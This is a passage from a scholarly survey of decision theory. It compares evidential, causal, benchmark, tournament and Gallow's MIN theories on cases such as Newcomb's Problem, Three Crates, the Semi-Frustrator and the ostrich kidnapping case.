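Wedgwood raises this problem himself. A predictor who expected you to choose the left box put $100 in it and $120 in the right box. If she expected you to choose the right box, she put $500 in it and $1,000 in the left. She is practically certain to be correct. Between the two boxes, Wedgwood's rule recommends the left one, since you would miss out on only $20 by choosing it and on $500 by choosing the right one. (He reports that many philosophers he asked disagree.) But you could always do something insane as well, such as giving all your money to the politician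 you most despise. Suppose there are n such options, each equally dreadful in both states. The left box's score then exceeds the right box's by

1,280/(n + 2) − 400

which is 240 when n is 0 and about 27 when n is 1, but −80 when n is 2. Two insane options are enough to reverse the recommendation, however bad they are. As n grows, the benchmark becomes nearly the same in both states, and the theory comes to rank the two boxes by their news value, as EDT does. MIN recommends the left box throughout, because it beats the right one by 480 and beats every insane option too.

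Wolfgang Schwarz does the same to the Psychopath Button in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, using the payoffs given earlier and adding a third option worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you are not. The benchmarks become −100 and 0. Pressing, which practically proves that you are a psychopath, now scores 10, and refraining scores 0.

Wedgwood replies that you should exclude insane options before you calculate the benchmark, and he counts an option as insane if another option dominates it. Schwarz points out that this rule would leave only one option in Newcomb's Problem, since opening both doors dominates opening one. Podgorski adds that EDT would also get Newcomb's Problem right with such a rule.

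R. A. Briggs, who named benchmark theory in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), objects that a tiny change to the payoffs can make Wedgwood's rule useless. In Podgorski's illustration, Babylon is worth −1 whatever Death predicts, and if he predicts Babylon the other two cities are worth −1 as well. Otherwise Aleppo and Damascus keep their earlier values. Staying in Aleppo falls about 266 short of the benchmark, going to Damascus falls about 366 short, and going to Babylon matches it. Babylon would win, but the rule excludes it because it is never better than the other cities and usually worse. If Babylon is made better by a minute fraction of a unit in the state where Death predicts it, the rule no longer excludes it, and benchmark theory says that you must go there. Under MIN, Aleppo beats Damascus by 200 and Babylon by about 101, with or without the change.

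Another of Schwarz's examples is awkward for MIN too. You can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin will do the same as you. Pressing neither pays $60 for certain. Your other payoffs depend on your twin:

| Your choice | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
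| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Benchmark theory recommends green, which pays less than $60 in every state. MIN doesn't recommend green, but it recommends red because of the figures for N. Red beats pressing neither by 85, pressing neither beats green by 80, and green beats red by 20. You drop the last of these comparisons and rank red first, although you expect it to pay only $5. The problem begins with the two-act rule, which ranks red above pressing neither. If you press neither, you expect that red would have paid $140 more, and if you press red, you expect that pressing neither would have paid only $55 more. EDT recommends pressing neither.

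### Tournaments and irrelevant alternatives

These failures have a common source, according to Podgorski, who proves a theorem about any theory that scores acts using the utilities they would have on learning of each choice. Suppose the comparison between two acts must not depend on what else is on the menu, a condition known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Then it can depend only on their news values. The proof uses a case with three acts:

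| On learning that you chose | A is worth | B is worth | C is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | r | p |
| B | q | s | u |
| C | p | t | p |

By the independence condition, the comparison of A with C uses only the four entries in their rows and columns. All four are p, so A and C must have the same score. B must therefore compare with A as it does with C. The comparison with A uses p, s, r and q, while the comparison with C uses p, s, t and u. Since r, q, t and u could be anything, they can make no difference. Only p and s, the news values of A and B, can matter. A theory that meets the condition is therefore either EDT or something less sensible that uses the same information, and it cannot extend the two-act rule.

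Podgorski responds by comparing acts in pairs instead of giving each act a single score. One act beats another when the two-act rule favours it. The permissible acts are the smallest group whose members all beat every act outside it, which social choice theorists call the *top cycle*. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only permissible act, so Podgorski agrees with Gallow about the Frustrator.

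Podgorski's theory and MIN differ on cycles. In Improvement Cycle, each box wins one match and loses one, so Podgorski's theory permits all three, whereas MIN requires P. Podgorski grants that the top cycle is an undiscriminating rule and mentions several stricter ones. But these rules also depend only on which box beat which, so they can't distinguish between P, Q and R. Gallow can object that Podgorski already uses the size of the advantages to decide each match, and so needs a reason to ignore the size of the victories.

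However, using the sizes makes the ranking of P and R depend on whether Q is available. If Q is removed from Improvement Cycle, but the 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected it remains, MIN requires you to choose R, which beats P by 15. When Q is available, MIN requires P and ranks R last, even though Q itself is impermissible. Podgorski regards changes of this kind, from forbidden to required, as especially bad breaches of independence, and proves that adding an impermissible act never affects which other acts are permissible under the top cycle. Gallow could naturally answer that Q is relevant, because the reasons to prefer P to Q and Q to R are both stronger than the reason to prefer R to P. That explains how the ranking changes, but a person who takes P still passes over R, which she has reason to prefer, because of a third box that she isn't going to take.

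### Three Crates

Podgorski's hard case comes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who used it in 2016 to argue against CDT. A demon who never errs has predicted which of three crates you will choose and filled them accordingly.

| | Demon predicted A | Demon predicted B | Demon predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only crate C is causally ratifiable. If you choose A, you expect that B would have been better by 1, and if you choose B, you expect that C would have been better by 1. If you choose C, every crate is empty, so no other choice would have been better. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist must therefore say that C is the only permissible choice, which they find implausible.

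The two-act rule produces another cycle, in which A beats C by 1,000, B beats A by 1, and C beats B by 1. Podgorski's theory permits all three crates, including A, which it would forbid if only A and B were available. Podgorski accepts this as the worst kind of violation of independence that the theory allows, and thinks permitting all three is a reasonable response to a puzzling case.

Benchmark theory recommends A, which beats its benchmark by 333. But if Wedgwood's rule first excludes A because B is never worse and sometimes better, then C scores 0 and B scores −0.5. The theory then recommends C, the answer that Hare and Hedden found implausible.

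MIN keeps the preference for A over C, and the two reasons of strength 1 are then tied. B comes top if you put B over A first, and A comes top if you put C over B first. Both orders are admissible, so MIN permits A and B and forbids C.

This result depends on the demon's being perfect. Suppose that, whichever crate you choose, there is a small probability e that he predicted each of the other two. Then

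N(A,C) = 1,000 − 1,002e

N(B,A) = 1 − e

N(C,B) = 1 − 2,003e

The reason to prefer B to A is now stronger than the reason to prefer C to B, so MIN permits only B. Podgorski's theory still permits all three crates until e passes 1/2,003 (about 0.05%). Above that, B beats C as well as A, and both theories require B. EDT recommends A for any small e, because someone who chooses A expects almost 1,000, while someone who chooses B expects almost nothing.

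## Objections from dominance, ratifiability and long-run wealth

MIN conflicts with two principles that a causalist may be unwilling to give up. One is that you should choose a causally ratifiable act if there is one. The other is that you should never choose a causally dominated act, which is the usual premise in the argument for opening both doors. Evidentialists object instead that people who follow MIN can expect to end up poorer.

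### Three Shells

Brian Skyrms devised a case in which ratifiability looks like a poor guide. You must choose one of three shells. A predictor who is never wrong has placed money under them according to which one she expected you to choose. Gallow uses these amounts:

| | Predicted F | Predicted G | Predicted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Shell G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

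Only F is ratifiable. If you choose F, you know that the other two shells are empty, but if you choose G, you know that H has a dollar more, and if you choose H, you know that G does. But choosing F gains you only $1 over G, while choosing G gains you $8 over F, so N(G,F) is 7. N(H,F) is also 7, and G and H tie. MIN therefore permits G and H and ranks the only ratifiable act last.

This hardly seems like a fault. F passes the test only because choosing it is a sign that nothing better is available, and everyone who chooses G or H gets $9. Orthodox CDT also rules out F, unless you are already about 90% confident that you will choose it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Spencer and Wells use a similar case against theories that put ratifiable acts ahead of all others, arguing that being ratifiable does not make an act more choiceworthy. Their view differs from MIN only for someone who is highly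 confident that she will choose F. They think she ought to take the dollar, since she believes the other shells are empty. Under MIN, she should still choose G or H, because her confidence about what she will choose makes no difference.

### The Semi-Frustrator

Dominance is harder to give up. In the Semi-Frustrator, you point to a white box or a black box and receive what is in it. The Frustrator has put $100 in the box she predicted you would not point to, and nothing in the other. Her prediction is certain to be correct if you point with your left hand, but no better than chance if you point with your right. Using your right hand costs a small fee, say $1.

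Whichever box you point to, using your left hand is better by $1 in both states, so each right-handed act is causally dominated. But people who use their left hand get nothing, and people who use their right hand get $49 on average. The pairwise comparisons form a cycle:

- right hand to black beats left hand to white by 98
- left hand to white beats right hand to white by 2
- right hand to white beats left hand to black by 98
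- left hand to black beats right hand to black by 2

MIN keeps both reasons of strength 98 and discards one of the reasons of strength 2. Pointing with your right hand then ranks first, either to white or to black depending on which reason MIN discards. MIN therefore permits only these two acts, both of which are dominated.

Spencer and Wells invented the case as a counterexample to the dominance principle. Their version swaps the hands. Using your right hand earns you an extra $5 but makes you 90% predictable, so right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50. They point out that a causalist can't attribute the right-handers' lower winnings to their surroundings, because everyone chooses in a room that contains the same $105. In Newcomb's Problem, by contrast, people who take one box usually choose in a room with a million dollars in it.

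Gallow is inclined to agree with them, though he advises caution about first impressions of such cases. Under MIN, you always have a reason to prefer an act to one that it dominates, but stronger reasons can override it when the reasons form a cycle. To make this seem less strange, he imagines that God asks you to name any natural number n and gives you n days in heaven. A larger number would dominate any answer you gave, yet it doesn't seem that every answer is forbidden. In his view, a fault that all the options share doesn't count against any of them. In the Semi-Frustrator, pointing to black with your right hand is certainly worse than doing so with your left. But if you point to black with your left, you will be certain that pointing to white would have been better.

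The analogy is imperfect because refusing dominated options leaves no number to choose, whereas two of the four acts in the Semi-Frustrator are undominated. The four acts share a weaker fault, which is that once you have chosen one, you are certain that some alternative would have been better. If a shared fault counts against none of them, it can't explain why using your left hand is forbidden, so Gallow needs to explain that by the sizes of the reasons, 98 against 2.

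The sizes don't always support the intuition, either. At a fee of $30, people who use their right hand still average $20 and people who use their left hand still get nothing. But the reasons from dominance now have a strength of 60 and the other two a strength of 40, so MIN permits only the left hand. MIN switches to the left hand at a fee of $25, while EDT recommends the right hand until the fee reaches $50.

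Podgorski's rule in *Tournament Decision Theory* comes closer to respecting dominance, since it permits a dominated act only if it also permits the act that dominates it. In the Semi-Frustrator, all four acts belong to the cycle, so the rule permits them all. This verdict fits the remark about everyone's sin better than MIN's does, but it allows you to point with your left hand even though you are then sure to get nothing.

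### What the case for both doors needs

Gallow rejects the general ban on dominated acts, but he can keep the dominance argument for opening both doors. That argument relies only on the weaker claim that you should choose an act that dominates *every* alternative, if there is one. Spencer and Wells separate this claim from the general ban and argue that it has no counterexamples among agents who know their own minds and reason perfectly. MIN satisfies it too, since an act that dominates every alternative beats each of them head to head and so ranks first. Opening both doors is such an act, but no act in the Semi-Frustrator dominates every alternative.

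Spencer and Wells offer a deeper reason for the difference. An act's actual value is the value of the outcome it would in fact produce. They think you must choose an act if you can know that it has the highest actual value and would still know this after choosing it. On the game show, you can know this about opening both doors without knowing what is behind door 1. In the Semi-Frustrator, you may be confident that the money is in the white box, but you lose that confidence if you decide to point to it with your left hand.

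An evidentialist has to deny that you objectively ought to maximise actual value. Arif Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the objective standard could instead be the value you would expect an act to have if you knew everything about which your choice gives you no evidence. They find this coherent but implausible. Suppose that in the Frustrator case the $100 is in box A. Your choice is evidence about where the money is, so Ahmed's standard leaves that fact out. By his standard, you objectively ought to take the guaranteed $40.

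### Where EDT and MIN part

EDT has no difficulty with the Semi-Frustrator or Three Shells, where it agrees with MIN. They disagree in a case from *Tournament Decision Theory* in which neither act dominates. If an extremely reliable predictor expected you to choose box A, she put $10,000 in it. If she expected you to choose box B, she put $1,000 in it and paid $1,000,000 into your bank account yesterday. MIN recommends A because choosing A makes you $10,000 richer than B would have, while choosing B makes you only $1,000 richer than A would have. EDT recommends B because people who choose B end up with $1,001,000.

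This table compares the theories on the main cases:

| Case | EDT | Orthodox CDT | MIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath Button | Refrain | Press, if less than 6% confident of pressing | Refrain |
| Murder Lesion, a miss worth −30 | Don't shoot | Shoot, if less than 32% confident of shooting | Don't shoot |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | Aleppo, if less than 80% confident of Aleppo | Aleppo |
| Cake in Damascus | Damascus | Damascus, if less than 80% confident of Aleppo | Damascus |
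| Improvement Cycle | P | Depends on act probabilities | P |
| Frustrator | C | A or B | C |
| Three Shells | G or H | G or H, if less than about 90% confident of F | G or H |
| Semi-Frustrator, $1 fee | Right hand | Left hand | Right hand |
| Newcomb's Problem | One door | Both doors | Both doors |
| Cake in Damascus with the gift | Aleppo | Damascus, if less than 80% confident of Aleppo | Damascus |
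| Banked million | B | A, if more than 9% confident of A | A |
| Murder Lesion, a miss worth −10 | Don't shoot | Shoot, if less than 73% confident of shooting | Shoot |
| Schwarz's red and green buttons | Neither | Depends on act probabilities | Red |

EDT and MIN agree in the first eight rows, so intuitions about those cases are no reason to prefer MIN to EDT. They disagree in the last five, which include Newcomb's Problem. Most decision theorists think that case favours MIN. EDT's verdicts are easier to accept in the last two rows, especially the one where MIN recommends passing up a guaranteed $60.

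The banked million case is harder to judge. Bassett considers both choices rational in such a case. Podgorski doubts that anyone could insist on B without treating good news about things outside your control as a reason to act. He also mentions a modified two-act rule that permits both acts whenever both are ratifiable. It gives Bassett's answer here, but it would also permit going to Aleppo in the plain cake case, where you are more likely to miss the cake.

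Much therefore depends on Newcomb's Problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, says that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. He describes realistic versions of the problem with moderately reliable predictions and argues that you should take both boxes in them.

An evidentialist might instead try to open both doors and keep the rest of her verdicts by refining EDT with a tickle defence. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines a theory of this kind, developed by Huttegger, on which deliberation gradually removes the correlation between act and state. The theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. But in a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing costs a little extra, ordinary EDT recommends staying, while on a plausible account of how the correlation fades, the refined theory gives no firm answer. So an evidentialist who adopts it may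 not keep all her other verdicts.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists have long asked causalists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Riches and Rationality* (2021), Gallow answers with a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box in Newcomb's Problem, and Chloe, who takes both. In their version, the visible box holds $1,000 and the predictor is 90% reliable. Over many rounds, Erica would average $900,000 per round and Chloe $101,000.

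Chloe replies that Erica had more money in front of her. She mentions Fred, who played with two transparent boxes, saw the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did in the same game. But she says Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one. Chloe accepts that rational choice should have some connection with long-run riches, and spends the rest of the conversation looking for that connection.

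One of her early proposals, the one behind deliberational CDT, fails in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X. The predictor is again 90% reliable. Deliberation settles when Chloe is 7/8 confident of taking X, but if she takes X that often, she averages $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe at first says she did as well as anyone could have in her circumstances, but she has to admit that this would be true only if the predictor couldn't predict her, and she knows it can.

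Chloe ends up with the two-act rule, which judges a choice by how much wealth it creates compared with the alternative. An heir's large fortune doesn't make him a wise investor. To judge his investments, you need to know how large the fortune would have been if he had chosen differently. Taking both boxes earns Chloe $1,000, and taking one box costs Erica $1,000. In the envelope game, someone who takes X expects to lose $10 by not taking Y, and someone who takes Y expects to lose $70 by not taking X. So Chloe now says that you must take X, which pays $10 on average, and Erica calls this silly.

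Erica has a point, because Chloe's answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's Problem, where Erica is richer because of a million that Chloe seldom finds. In the envelope game, the extra $100 that comes with Erica's choice is in the envelope she leaves behind, and the $20 she takes was also available to Chloe. So Chloe can't blame her poverty on having been given less, and can say only that Erica left more money behind. The game also has the structure of Egan's cases, and MIN requires the risky act in it.

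The dialogue ends without agreement. Erica claims credit for her long-run wealth because leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the million is there. Chloe objects that the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, so nothing Erica did caused her to get the millions. Erica grants this but thinks the evidence is enough for her to deserve credit. Chloe calls that "a whole can of worms", and Erica goes home "perfectly happy" with her original view.

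### Paying to switch boxes

Unequal endowments can't explain every case in which causalists end up poorer. Gallow himself describes one such case, with three boxes, in *Escaping the Cycle* (2022). If the predictor expected you to take A, she put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If she expected B, the money is in C and the bill in A. If she expected C, the money is in A and the bill in B. She is 80% reliable, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other boxes.

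A causalist tells an assistant which box she wants. If she names A, the assistant rules out C and offers to switch her to B for $60. With only A and B available, B is worth $70 more than A whichever of them she ends up with, so she pays. She would likewise pay to switch to C if she had named B, or to A if she had named C. On average, the box she ends up with is worth nothing, and she has spent $60. She could have had the same box free by naming it at the start and refusing to switch. An evidentialist is indifferent between the boxes, so she refuses the offer and breaks even.

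Chloe's distinction between created and inherited wealth doesn't help, because the causalist's own choices lose the $60. Gallow concedes the loss but compares it to a tragedy of the commons among the stages of one person's life. If you can't bind your later self, you may choose rationally at each stage and the choices together may still be ruinous.

This argument targets a weaker principle than MIN, one that orthodox and deliberational causalists also accept: with two options, you should choose the one that has the higher utility whichever you choose. But Gallow still favours his 2020 theory, and uses it to answer the complaint about irrelevant alternatives. He proposes that a new option is irrelevant only if it creates no cycle with the old ones. MIN discards a preference only when it would complete a cycle, so it never violates the revised principle. Critics may feel that the revision exempts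 exactly the cases in dispute. Gallow justifies it by arguing that a new option that completes a cycle gives you a new reason. If you would choose A over C and C over B, adding C gives you a reason to prefer A to B.

Evidentialists also pay to avoid their own later choices. In another of Gallow's examples, you choose between two boxes on behalf of an orphan called Oliver, and one of them always has $10 more than the other. Oliver can see inside and begs you to take the fuller box. An evidentialist takes the emptier one, because choosing it is a sign that both boxes are well filled. She will take $60 from Oliver to stop him from telling her what he sees, because she knows that she would then take the fuller box. She can offer the causalist's excuse that she can't bind her later self. If she could, she would listen to Oliver and commit herself to the emptier box. If the excuse is good, it works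 for both theories, and the $60 losses don't favor either one.

### A charge against EDT without Newcomb

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) want a case in which no later choice is at stake. They use Gallow's formulas for EDT and CDT, but doubt that Newcomb's Problem shows what is wrong with managing the news, because some theories recommend taking one box for other reasons.

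In their case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light on two occasions, and his captors erase his memory in between. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He is certain he will make the same decision each time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which occasion this is.

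If John doesn't pay, the red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the light he is looking at may be one that he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version where the two lights differ in brightness, so that he never has the same experience twice, his confidence if he pays is about 87%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. Yet the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, so here the evidentialist ends up poorer and gains nothing. Under MIN, John should keep his dollar, because paying costs him money whichever way the coin fell.

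An evidentialist can reply in several ways. She can require acts to be ratifiable, which Isaacs and Levinstein think would plausibly change the verdict, but they object that this requirement sometimes forbids every act. She can distrust a case that involves erased memories, though they say the case works equally well with twins who are sure to choose alike. They also note that Ahmed (2021) reserves the comparison with an ostrich for theories that recommend altering your beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes you think all is well. EDT doesn't recommend that. But this reply only rejects the ostrich label, and John has still paid a dollar for better news about a coin he can't affect.
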